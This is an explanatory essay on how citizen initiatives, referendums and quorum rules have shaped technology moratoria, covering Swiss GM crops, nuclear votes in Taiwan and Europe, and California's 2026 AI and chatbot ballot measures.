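# Citizen votes on technology moratoria and what they imply for AI

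## What a citizen vote on a technology can and cannot decide

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year halt on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has kept extending it, most recently in June 2025, and it now runs to the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* by the SECB, a Swiss federal committee of experts on biosafety.

In direct democracy, citizens decide particular questions themselves instead of leaving them to elected representatives. Citizens in Switzerland, the United States, Italy, Taiwan and elsewhere have voted on nuclear power, modified crops, fracking (cracking rock underground to release oil and gas) and, in 2026, data centers, the warehouses of computer chips on which artificial intelligence runs. Some people have tried to use such votes to regulate AI companies directly. Californians filed at least six AI proposals for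 the 2026 ballot, roughly half of them about chatbots. The most ambitious would have set up a state AI Safety Commission that could license what companies' systems can do and refuse them permission to go further. It did not reach the ballot (Ballotpedia, *California 2026 ballot propositions*, 2026). Even if it had, a majority vote would have settled only part of the matter.

### Who starts a vote, and whom it binds

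A *popular initiative* is a proposal written by citizens that goes to a binding vote if they collect enough signatures. Environmental and consumer groups used one to propose the Swiss crop halt. A *citizen-triggered referendum* also needs signatures, but the vote is on a law or decision that officials have already adopted. Swiss trade unions used one to challenge a law loosening the rules on Sunday shopping, and narrowly lost on the day of the crop vote in 2005, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss back GM moratorium and Sunday shopping*.

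A *referred measure* is a question that a parliament, council or government puts to voters without any petition. Taiwan held one on 28 November 2026, when voters chose to scrap the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, under which the island had phased out its nuclear plants. The opposition Kuomintang had pushed the question through the legislature with the help of a smaller ally (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026). An *advisory vote* tells officials what voters want but does not bind them. The usual example is New Zealand, where enough signatures trigger a consultative vote and parliament then decides (Egger and Magni-Berton, *The Global State of Direct Democracy 2024*, 2024).

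These categories overlap because "advisory" describes the force of a vote, not who started it. New Zealand's votes, for example, begin with a petition but are only advisory. People commonly call all of these votes referendums, and specialists are not much more consistent. Egger and Magni-Berton acknowledge that the definitions "are not yet settled", and they use "plebiscite" for votes that politicians call.

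Whoever starts a vote writes the question. Taiwan's ballot asked whether voters supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" and so abolishing the old policy. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reported that about 62% said yes, based on preliminary results. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, said he had barely seen the issue during the campaign. He thought the Kuomintang wanted it on the ballot to bring out its supporters for the local elections held that day. Petitioners can have ulterior motives too, but they have to find many people willing to sign.

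The kind of vote can also change the outcome. A Swiss popular initiative needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons (the 26 member states of the Swiss federation), while a citizen-triggered referendum on an ordinary law needs only a majority of voters. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2006) gives the official results. The crop halt won by 1,125,835 votes to 896,482 and carried every canton. The shopping law won by 1,026,833 to 1,003,900 but had a yes majority in only seven cantons, so it would have failed as an initiative.

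### Moratorium, ban, or a vote on every project

A *moratorium* halts an activity for a fixed period or until a stated condition is met, while a *ban* has no end date. Conserve Ohio, for example, has been collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would ban large data centers throughout Ohio. A milder option is to keep the technology legal but require a vote on each project. A town might allow a data center only if its residents approve that particular one, so every developer would have to win a local campaign before building.

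A moratorium is easier to ask for than a ban, because people who only want more research or more time can vote for it alongside people who want the technology gone. But a moratorium lapses unless someone renews it, and that may not be up to the voters. A ban stays in force until those who want the technology back get it lifted.

The labels "moratorium" and "ban" are a poor guide to how much a measure stops, or for how long. The Swiss moratorium is meant to be temporary, but it will have lasted twenty-five years if it runs its current course. It does not cover field trials or the sale of modified food and animal feed, though a narrowly defined ban could easily stop less than it does.

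### Six stages

A proposal to halt a technology has to get through six stages before it has done what its backers wanted.

1. It must qualify for the ballot, through signatures or a vote of officials.
2. It must win, under whatever majority and turnout rules apply.
3. It must survive legal challenge. Judges can strike a measure down because it breaks a constitution, or because of preemption, the rule by which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law.
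4. Officials must apply it, which means writing regulations and refusing permits.
5. It must last, through later legislatures and later votes.
6. It must change what happens to the technology. A halt achieves little if companies had no plans to build, or if they simply build across the border.

Success at one stage says little about the next, mainly because different people decide each one and they are answering different questions.

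Take the first two. A signature drive tests money and organization at least as much as it tests support, a complaint that the Harvard Law Review's *Putting the Initiative Back Together* (2025) makes at length. Californians filed 617 initiatives for the elections from 2010 to 2024, and 70 of them qualified, on Ballotpedia's yearly figures. Initiatives that do get to a vote have much better odds: in the 2022 elections, voters across the United States passed 19 of 29. (Plenty of those 617 filings were probably never serious, so the first figure makes things look worse than they are for a well-funded campaign.)

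Judges reviewing a measure decide whether it is lawful, regardless of the size of the majority that passed it. Its supporters also can't count on officials to carry it out. Agencies and legislators apply voter-made laws with "varying degrees of enthusiasm", according to *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?*, a guide from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. For this reason, some Californian measures now include money for independent lawyers in case state officials refuse to defend the law in court.

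Taiwan's vote, which was meant to revive a technology rather than halt one, shows that a winning result can still be far from taking effect. The nuclear phase-out was government policy, and no law had banned nuclear power. The vote ended the policy but did not order anyone to build or restart a plant. The last working plant shut down in 2025 and, with refurbishment under way, could restart in about two years. The cabinet said it would respect the result, then listed three conditions for any restart: assured safety, a solution for the waste, and "social consensus", some of which the 62% vote had arguably supplied.

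How long a result lasts depends heavily on where the vote is held. In California, the legislature generally cannot change an initiative law without voters' approval unless the measure itself allows it, and only another popular vote can change a constitutional amendment. Campaigners who expect a hostile legislature therefore tend to write amendments. In Taiwan, for two years after a vote, legislators may not amend or repeal a law that voters initiated, or bring back one that voters repealed, according to *Are referendum results binding?*, by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that compares electoral rules.

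What helps a measure at one stage can also hurt it at another. A sweeping ban is easy to explain to voters, but it gives courts more grounds to object. Careful exemptions make a measure easier to defend and administer, but each one lets some use of the technology continue. The easiest vote to win is one that halts something nobody was planning to do. Even a large number of successful votes is therefore weak evidence that voting stops technologies.

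### The rules in six places

A federal initiative in Switzerland can only amend the constitution, according to ch.ch's *Popular initiative*, the Swiss authorities' guide for citizens. Parliament may declare an initiative invalid if it mixes unrelated subjects or violates binding international law, such as the prohibition of torture. Parliament can also offer an alternative, called a *counter-proposal*, as either a constitutional article or an ordinary law, and the initiative's backers may then withdraw it.

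Italy is stricter about what citizens can propose. According to the constitutional text in International IDEA's *Issues in relation to which referendums are optional at the national level*, petitioners can force a vote only to repeal all or part of a law, and never one on taxes, the budget or the ratification of a treaty. Italians who want to stop a technology can therefore force a vote only if there is a law that permits or promotes it. They can also propose a bill with 50,000 signatures, but parliament can reject it.

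The European Citizens' Initiative, which the Treaty of Lisbon introduced, lets citizens sign a proposal but not vote on it. If a million sign, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must respond, though it can reject the proposal.

| Place | What citizens can put forward | Signatures | Time to collect them | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Amendment to the federal constitution | 100,000 | 18 months | Majority of voters and majority of cantons |
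| California | State law, or amendment to the state constitution | 546,651 for a law; 874,641 for an amendment | 180 days | Majority of votes |
| Ohio | Amendment to the state constitution | 413,487, with a minimum in each of 44 counties | No limit | Majority of votes |
| Italy | Repeal of all or part of a law | 500,000 (or a request from five regional councils) | Set by ordinary law | Majority of votes, if most eligible voters take part |
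| Taiwan | Principles for a new law, repeal of a law, or a major policy | 1.5% of the electorate | Six months | More yes than no votes, with yes votes from a quarter of eligible voters |
| European Union | Request that the Commission propose a law | 1 million | 12 months | No vote takes place |

The American signature requirements change over time. California's, listed in the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*, are based on turnout in the 2022 governor's race, so initiatives filed after the November 2026 election will have new requirements. Ohio's, reported in Signal Akron's *Longshot Ohio data center ban amendment clears first hurdle*, is for the 2026 ballot.

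Conserve Ohio had only 76,626 signatures for its proposed data center ban when it gave up on the 2026 ballot, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). The group is now aiming for 2027, which it can do because petitions in Ohio can circulate indefinitely, as Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)* notes. A 180-day limit like California's would have ended the drive.

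The wait between qualifying and voting varies just as widely. Swiss initiatives can wait years for a vote while the government and parliament deliberate. The crop initiative is dated 18 September 2003 and came to a vote more than two years later. The Central Election Commission's *Referendum Act* (2025) requires Taiwan to hold the vote within three to six months of accepting a petition.

### Frontier AI, and where its developers are

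*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, discuss a contract and explain a medical scan. A model gains its abilities through training, in which computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers. The models that count as frontier keep changing, so the term is awkward to use in a law that voters cannot easily revise.

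*Compute*, the computing power used to train and run these models, is easier to restrict because it can be measured and comes from chips in particular buildings, in places where residents can vote. A finished model is much harder to confine. The Swiss moratorium on growing genetically modified crops applies to every field in the country, but anyone with an internet connection can use a model trained abroad. In this respect, AI resembles imported animal feed, which the moratorium did not cover.

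Most of the leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China, with the United Kingdom, home of Google DeepMind, some way behind. None of the three countries lets citizens force a national vote. In *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026*, Egger and Magni-Berton (2026) trace the lack of such a right in the United States partly to James Madison, who helped write the constitution and took it as obvious that direct democracy could work only in a small territory. China's constitution lets only the National People's Congress amend it and gives citizens no national initiative. In the United Kingdom, a national referendum needs an act of Parliament, and Parliament referred the 2016 Brexit question to voters in this way.

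Nearly half of American states, with about two-thirds of the country's population, have some form of citizen initiative. They include California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters.

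## Getting on the ballot: signatures, money and deals

Most citizen initiatives fail before anyone votes on them. Californians submitted 2,152 proposals between 1911, when the state adopted the process, and late 2025, and 19% collected enough signatures to qualify. Voters passed 35% of the 401 that reached a ballot, according to Klaus, Singer and Baldassare's *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy* (2025), so about one proposal in fifteen became law. A smaller share has qualified recently, about 11% for the elections from 2010 to 2024.

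### The price of a signature

To put a new law on the California ballot, a campaign must collect 546,651 valid signatures in 180 days, or about 3,000 a day. Volunteers almost never collect that many, according to the Hoover Institution guide, so campaigns hire firms that charge by the signature and raise their rates as deadlines approach. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* gives the average price in 2024 as $15.08 for each required signature. At that rate, getting a new law on the ballot costs about $8.2 million, before any advertising.

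Signature prices vary a lot from year to year. The national average cost per required signature rose from $8.09 in 2020 to $12.70 in 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measures cost per required signatures analysis*. The most expensive drive of 2022 cost $18.8 million and was for California's Proposition 27, on online sports betting, which voters rejected overwhelmingly. Campaigns also compete for the same signature gatherers, and a story carried by the news site ArcaMax counted 44 active initiatives in California before the 2026 election.

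A campaign may also be unable to use most of the 180 days. Officials had to finish verifying signatures for the November 2026 ballot by June 25. The secretary of state therefore recommended submitting them by April 17 if counties needed to check only a random sample, and by January 12 if they had to check every one. A campaign that got permission to start in early February had about ten weeks before the April date and needed some 7,700 valid signatures a day.

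Where there is no time limit, a campaign with little money can at least keep going, as Conserve Ohio is doing. Its petition, which would ban data centers above 25 megawatts, was about 337,000 signatures short at the deadline of July 1, 2026. Buying those at the 2022 national average would have cost about $4.3 million. (A petition for a vote in a single town needs far fewer signatures, so opponents of data centers have had an easier time locally.)

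Switzerland requires much less of petitioners, who have eighteen months to collect 100,000 signatures, under 2% of the electorate. To put a proposed law on the ballot in California, petitioners need signatures from about 2.4% of the state's 23 million voters in six months. As a share of the electorate, that is roughly four times the Swiss monthly pace. Even so, Swiss initiatives against 5G mobile networks failed to collect enough signatures in time, and operators kept building the networks.

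A Swiss petition for a moratorium of at least five years on electronic voting also failed. The committee behind it began collecting signatures in 2019 and gave up in 2020, citing the pandemic. By then, Swiss Post had suspended its e-voting system after researchers found serious flaws in the published code, and the federal government had dropped its plan to make e-voting a regular way to vote. Three cantons resumed trials in 2023 with a reworked system. The petitioners got most of the pause they wanted without a vote, but security flaws caused it, and they had no say in when it ended.

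### Measures aimed at the AI developers

Three of the California filings would have given the state power over companies that build frontier AI. Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area resident who had never worked on a campaign, filed two of them on December 1, 2025.

His better-known measure would have created an AI Safety Commission. The official summary, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, is milder than his first version and does not mention licenses. Large AI companies would have had to submit a plan covering job losses, safety and loss of human control, and to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities. The seven-member commission could then have limited the expansion if it found the plan inadequate.

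Oldham's second measure covered fewer companies but set stricter rules. It applied to nonprofits and public benefit corporations, which are businesses with a stated public mission. These organizations would have needed a commission's approval before "substantially expanding" their systems' capabilities, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). State officials expected each commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with the regulated companies paying most of it. Neither measure called for a moratorium, but both would have given officials a way to slow frontier development if they had survived in court.

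Oldham could start collecting signatures in the first week of February 2026, but he withdrew both measures on February 26. He told Politico that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had intimidated him into dropping them, according to SFist's *East Bay man scraps ballot measures due to pressure from OpenAI* (2026). The pressure came after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior employee at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Oldham said he had written the proposals himself, with legal help from chatbots.

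The family connection gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask who was behind the measures, since a rival might well pay to have a competitor regulated. But Oldham's proposals covered AI companies in general, so they would have been an odd way for Anthropic to target a competitor. The proposals would probably have failed without any pressure, because Oldham had about seven weeks left before the recommended deadline and showed no sign of having the roughly $8 million that a signature drive costs.

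The third filing came from Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. It would have let a new state board reverse for-profit conversions, as far back as January 1, 2024, by nonprofits with a scientific mission and more than $1 billion in assets, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The obvious target was OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

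OpenAI had a reasonable answer to this measure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already examined its restructuring and allowed it after the company agreed to place roughly 25% of its assets in a nonprofit, CalMatters reported. The coalition also had no obvious way to pay for a signature drive, and its website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people for money. The measure did not reach the ballot.

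### The chatbot initiatives

The money in California went into a narrower fight over children's use of chatbots, which began in the legislature. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 1064 covered companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. It would have stopped companies from offering one to minors if it was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit conversation. OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

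Newsom did sign a milder bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. It requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Newsom also promised to work on another bill in 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on technology lobbyists and planned to return to the legislature with a stronger bill, as Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported. On October 22 the group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, also filed a ballot initiative that would have barred minors from using certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day, and set damages that companies would owe when a chatbot or social media product harmed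 a child.

OpenAI filed a rival initiative on December 5. It largely repeated what SB 243 already required, and critics told CalMatters that the company was trying to head off stronger protections. Under a clause in each measure, only the one with more yes votes would take effect if both passed. This made the milder measure useful to OpenAI even if the stricter one was popular. For example, if 58% of voters had approved Common Sense Media's measure and 60% had approved OpenAI's, the stricter rules would have been void despite their majority support.

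The vote never happened, because the two sides merged their proposals on January 9, 2026. Common Sense Media gave up the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also gave up a new right for families to sue, which Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* singled out as the main change in enforcement. OpenAI accepted a good deal more than it had first proposed, including:

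- technology to estimate users' ages, with protective settings for minors
- parental controls
- a ban on advertising targeted at children
- yearly independent audits

The California Attorney General's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) is technically an amendment to OpenAI's filing. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new rules, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful ones. People could still have sued over breaches of the rules in SB 243, and parents could have sought damages for actual harm under other state laws, though not through class actions.

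Each side had something to gain. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had credibility with parents and lawmakers, and that trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license" to operate. OpenAI was also facing several lawsuits over suicides at the time. Common Sense Media avoided a campaign against a much richer opponent and gained a partner that could pay for signatures. OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to two unnamed people in a story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

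The sponsors expected to begin collecting signatures in February but halted the effort. Other child safety groups had objected to the measure's contents and to Common Sense Media negotiating alone with OpenAI. They were still worried in March, when a coalition including the privacy group EPIC (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure fully.

The subject then went back to the legislature. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill built on the initiative's framework, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, but the June version of SB 1119 went further. It counted severe psychological harm as well as physical harm. It limited children to one hour in a single conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changed the setting. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families could sue over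 actual harm.

Lawmakers narrowed the right to sue a few days before the final vote, in late August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak with Newsom the week before, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relied on a Politico report. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the change.

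OpenAI (2026) backed the bill in a letter to Newsom, saying it built partly on the company's own work on the initiative. Newsom signed it on September 10. The final law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). California therefore enacted a chatbot law without a public vote in the year the initiatives were meant to produce one.

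### Filing a measure in order to withdraw it

Steyer had been open about preferring this outcome. When he announced the merger, he said that ideally lawmakers would pass similar rules quickly, which "would save us a lot of money". An initiative can be useful to its sponsor as a threat, and the best result for the sponsor may be that lawmakers act before it goes to a vote.

A sponsor that wants a deal first has to convince opponents that it can pay for the signatures and would probably win. The opponents then weigh a compromise against the cost of a campaign and the risk of a law they had no part in writing. Lawmakers may also prefer a deal because it lets them hold hearings and fix the text. About a decade ago, California made such deals easier by letting sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election, even after handing in signatures.

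Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, used this option in 2018. He paid for a signature drive for a data privacy initiative, then withdrew the initiative when the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in its place.

Two sides can also threaten each other with competing initiatives. In 2026 Uber sponsored an initiative to guarantee victims of car accidents at least 75% of any damages, which would have cut into their lawyers' fees. The Consumer Attorneys of California sponsored one that would have imposed stricter rules on ride-hailing companies, including yearly fingerprint checks for drivers. Ballotpedia reported that both sides withdrew their initiatives after reaching a compromise. OpenAI's first chatbot measure looks similar because it gave the company something to trade away.

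The effect of the chatbot initiatives as threats is harder to judge. They clearly influenced the wording of SB 1119. But Newsom had promised a new bill in his veto message, before anyone filed an initiative, and the Senate passed its version of SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0. Lawmakers might well have passed some chatbot law in 2026 anyway.

It is also unclear how frightening the threat was. Steyer said his group's polling showed overwhelming support across party lines for stronger protections. In summer 2025, Klaus and colleagues asked Californians a related question, whether they were concerned about family members using AI for companionship, and found that 46% were and 43% were not. They also point out that voters who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no.

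John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, thought Common Sense Media had bargained badly. He told KQED that a group normally proposes something very strong, perhaps too strong, and uses it to negotiate with the legislature (his remarks also appear in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). Common Sense Media made its concessions to OpenAI first, which left it less to bargain with. The June version of SB 1119 supports his view, since it restored a right to sue that the group had already given up.

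Campaigners for an AI pause could try the same tactic, but they would need a rich backer or a petition close to qualifying. Oldham had neither, so his measures gave AI companies little reason to offer him a compromise.

### Whether a company can lock in weak rules

Bennett worried more about what would happen if the merged measure passed. California's lawmakers need voters' approval to amend an initiative law unless the law provides otherwise, so whoever writes a measure decides how hard it will be to change. Common Sense Media's original measure would have let lawmakers amend it by a simple majority, but the merged measure kept the two-thirds vote of each house that OpenAI's had required.

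Two-thirds means 27 of California's 40 senators and 54 of its 80 Assembly members, so an AI company could have blocked an amendment with the support of only 14 senators. Amendments would also have had to be consistent with the measure's purposes, which would have given a company grounds to challenge any it disliked. Bennett argued that because the technology is changing so quickly, lawmakers have to be able to revise the rules in a year or two when new dangers appear.

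This matters most if the rules start out weak, as the critics thought they did. The merged measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Bennett's group and Tech Oversight California complained that the definition left out mental and emotional distress. EPIC objected to the limits on lawsuits and to a company writing the rules for harms it is accused of causing.

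Companies have done this before with much more money. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other gig companies spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from a state law that would have made them treat drivers as employees. Voters passed it. Most amendments required a seven-eighths vote in each house, so in practice the legislature could almost never amend it.

Padilla's version of the objection rested partly on a mistake. He said the merged measure would make the law too hard to update because it would amend the state constitution, as CalMatters and KQED both reported at the time. But the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) calls it a statutory initiative, and its text amends an ordinary code, not the constitution. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* noted that lawmakers could amend Common Sense Media's original measure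 after it took effect.

Common Sense Media answered the lock-in objection only indirectly, by arguing that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country whether voters or legislators passed it. Common Sense Media (2026) also stressed that it had written the merged text itself and would use any available route, including quick action by the legislature. After a veto and a year of industry lobbying, the group had some reason to doubt that waiting for lawmakers would produce anything better.

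A high bar for amendments can also protect a good law. Companies lobby legislatures year after year, and a measure is easier to weaken, as well as to strengthen, when lawmakers can rewrite it by a simple majority. The two-thirds rule was also looser than California's default, which requires another statewide vote.

These are decent arguments for a two-thirds rule in a measure written by a company's critics. They are less convincing when the company helped write the measure, because the rule then protects terms the company was willing to accept. The Senate's 39–0 vote shows that a two-thirds majority for chatbot rules was possible in 2026. But OpenAI later endorsed that bill, and finding 27 senators to support one the company was fighting would be harder.

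## Turnout and minimum-participation rules

In some places, people who don't vote can defeat a ballot measure. Switzerland and California count only the votes cast, so a measure can pass at any turnout. Italy and Taiwan require a minimum level of participation, called a *quorum*. In August 2025, about 74% of voters in Taiwan's referendum supported restarting a nuclear plant, but the proposal failed because there were too few yes votes to meet the quorum.

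### High turnout and low turnout

The main national votes on nuclear power and genetic engineering don't clearly show that either low or high turnout favors restrictions. Low turnout might favor them, since people who fear a technology have a strong reason to vote and most others don't, but high turnout might too, if alarm brings out people who rarely vote.

| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Did the restrictive side win? |
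|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978 | Open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant | 64% | 49.5% yes | Yes |
| Switzerland, February 1979 | Give nearby voters a say over nuclear plants | 50% | 48.8% yes | No |
| Sweden 1980 | Three options, all ending in a nuclear phase-out | 76% | Slower phase-out beat a ten-year one, 39.1% to 38.7% | Yes, in the slower form |
| Switzerland 1984 | No further nuclear plants | 42% | 45.0% yes | No |
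| Italy 1987 | Repeal rules that helped the state site nuclear plants | 65% | 80.6% yes | Yes |
| Switzerland 1990 | Nuclear phase-out | 40% | 47.1% yes | No |
| Switzerland 1990 | Ten-year halt to new nuclear plants | 40% | 54.5% yes | Yes |
| Switzerland 1998 | Strict limits on genetic engineering | 41% | 33.3% yes | No |
| Switzerland 2003 | Nuclear phase-out | 50% | 33.7% yes | No |
| Switzerland 2003 | Extend the halt to new nuclear plants | 50% | 41.6% yes | No |
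| Switzerland 2005 | Five-year halt to growing modified crops | 42% | 55.7% yes | Yes |
| Italy 2011 | Repeal a law allowing new nuclear plants | 55% | 94.1% yes | Yes |
| Switzerland 2016 | Faster nuclear phase-out | 45% | 45.8% yes | No |
| Taiwan 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing nuclear plants | 55% | 59.5% yes | No |
| Taiwan 2021 | Resume work on the Lungmen nuclear plant | 41% | 47.2% yes | Yes |
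| Taiwan 2025 | Restart the Maanshan nuclear plant | 30% | 74.2% yes | Yes, because of the quorum |
| Taiwan 2026 | End the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 63% | 62.0% yes | No |

In Switzerland, the restrictive side won twice, both times at turnouts of 40% to 42%, and the three proposals with the highest turnout all lost. Taiwan looks similar, since the restrictive side won the two votes that drew the fewest voters. In Austria, Sweden and Italy, however, restrictions won at turnouts between 55% and 76%.

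Even the Swiss pattern is weak, because restrictions also lost in 1984 and 1998 at about the same turnout. On the same day in September 1990, the Swiss rejected a nuclear phase-out and approved a ten-year halt to new plants. The electorate was the same, so the different results must be due to the content of the two proposals.

Seventeen questions on fifteen voting days are too few to settle the matter, especially as other things changed along with turnout. Italy voted after the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which probably raised both turnout and opposition to nuclear power. Italy's quorum also guarantees that any successful repeal there has a turnout above 50%. Other questions on the same ballot also raise turnout. The two Swiss nuclear initiatives of May 2003 were voted on with seven other proposals, including some on rents and health costs, and Taiwan's 2018 nuclear question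 was one of ten, held alongside local elections.

### What a yes from 23% of the electorate is worth

In the Swiss vote on genetically modified crops, 55.7% of voters said yes, and turnout was about 42%. This means about 23% of all eligible voters said yes, 18% or 19% said no, and the rest, well over half, did not vote.

An opponent can fairly object that fewer than one citizen in four voted for the moratorium. The usual reply is that abstainers had the chance to vote and accept the outcome. This reply is stronger in Switzerland than in most places, because voters receive their ballot papers and an official booklet by post and can return their votes the same way. Swiss abstainers also change from vote to vote. *The Underexplored Species* (Sciarini et al., 2016) reports, based on official records from Geneva, that many citizens vote on some questions and skip others. Someone who skipped the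 crop vote could well have voted on a proposal they objected to more.

Still, not voting is poor evidence of consent, because people also abstain when they find a question confusing, are busy, or expect the result to make no difference. The crop vote was close enough that abstainers would have reversed it if all of them had voted and split about 54 to 46 against.

If a 42% turnout leaves a popular vote without a mandate, the same objection applies almost equally to the Swiss parliament that recommended rejecting the initiative. That parliament was elected in 2003 at a turnout of about 45%. The moratorium took effect regardless, and parliament has kept extending it for two decades despite its thin support.

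The same result would have failed in Taiwan, which requires yes votes from a quarter of the electorate. Switzerland's 1990 halt to new nuclear plants would also have failed under that rule, because about 22% of the electorate voted for it.

### How a quorum can reward staying home

A *turnout quorum* requires a minimum number of people to vote, whichever way they vote, while an *approval quorum* requires a minimum number of yes votes. The two rules give opponents very different incentives.

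Suppose a place has 1,000 eligible voters, of whom 450 favor a measure, 150 oppose it, and 400 don't care and will stay home. The law sets a turnout quorum of 50%, or 500 voters.

- If the opponents vote, turnout is 600. The quorum is met, and the measure passes by 450 to 150.
- If the opponents stay home, turnout is 450. The quorum is not met, and the measure fails with 100% of the vote.

Voting no is therefore the opponents' worst option. Turnout falls below 500 once 101 of the 150 stay away, so they don't need a complete boycott. The abstentions of the 400 indifferent people in effect count as votes against the measure. A boycott also weakens the secret ballot, because anyone seen at the polling station is probably a supporter.

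If an approval quorum of 25% replaces the turnout quorum, the measure needs 250 yes votes. It passes whether or not its opponents vote, so they gain nothing by staying home. But an approval quorum can still block a popular measure. If only 240 people vote for it and 10 vote against it, it fails with 96% of the vote.

Opponents of a ballot measure sometimes boycott the vote to keep turnout below the required minimum. In Italy, Prime Minister Matteo Renzi encouraged people to abstain from a 2016 vote on offshore drilling, which failed at a turnout of about 31%. *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) compared national votes in European Union countries and found that turnout quorums went with noticeably lower turnout, so these rules seem to reduce the broad participation they are meant to ensure.

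The best argument for a quorum is that it stops a tiny group from making law while others aren't paying attention. With no minimum, 60 yes votes against 40 would bind all 1,000 people in the example. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, nevertheless recommends against both turnout and approval quorums. It objects that a turnout quorum treats abstainers as opponents, and that an approval quorum creates a difficult political situation when a measure wins a majority and still fails.

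Quorums make it harder for voters to change existing policy, whether they want to halt a permitted technology or save one that officials are already phasing out. In 2008, 91% of Lithuanian voters supported keeping the Ignalina nuclear plant open for longer, but the vote failed because turnout was 48%, just under the required half. The yes votes came from 43% of the electorate, far more than Taiwan's rule requires. Even a valid yes might not have saved the plant, because Lithuania had promised to close it when it joined the European Union.

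### Taiwan's nuclear votes

Taiwan once had a 50% turnout quorum, and it worked much as in the example. In March 2008, Taiwan held two referendums on applying to join the United Nations on the same day as its presidential election. About 76% of the electorate voted for president, but only 36% took part in each referendum, which means more than half the people who came to vote for president declined to take part. Both proposals failed to meet the quorum, despite yes shares of 94% and 87%.

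In December 2017, lawmakers lowered the thresholds for starting and passing a referendum (Taipei Times, 2017). The new approval quorum required yes votes from at least a quarter of the electorate. Both of the 2008 proposals would have met it, with yes votes from 32% and 29% of the electorate.

The first nuclear vote under the new rule was a citizen-triggered referendum in November 2018 on repealing a clause in the Electricity Act that required all nuclear plants to close by 2025. Repeal won by 5,895,560 votes to 4,014,215, with about 30% of the electorate voting yes. The phase-out continued anyway. Two months later the economics minister, Shen Jong-chin, ruled out any extensions or restarts. According to World Nuclear News, he cited "strong public objection", even though the pro-nuclear side had just won by nearly 1.9 million votes.

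In June 2019 the legislature separated referendums from elections, moving them to the fourth Saturday of August in every second year, starting in 2021 (Taipei Times, 2025). The pandemic then delayed the 2021 votes until December. A popular initiative to resume work on the unfinished Lungmen plant lost by 4,262,451 votes to 3,804,755, so the quorum did not affect the result. Voters also narrowly rejected a proposal to put referendums back on election days.

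The quorum decided the next vote, on 23 August 2025. The last reactor at the Maanshan plant had closed in May, and the opposition parties used their majority in the legislature to put a restart on the ballot. The question asked whether the plant should continue operating once regulators had confirmed that there were no safety concerns. The official count is in the Central Election Commission's *114年全國性公民投票案第21案投開票結果表* (2025):

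- 4,341,432 people voted yes and 1,511,693 voted no
- another 53,245 ballots were invalid
- turnout was 29.53% of 20,002,091 eligible voters
- the yes votes came from 21.70% of the electorate

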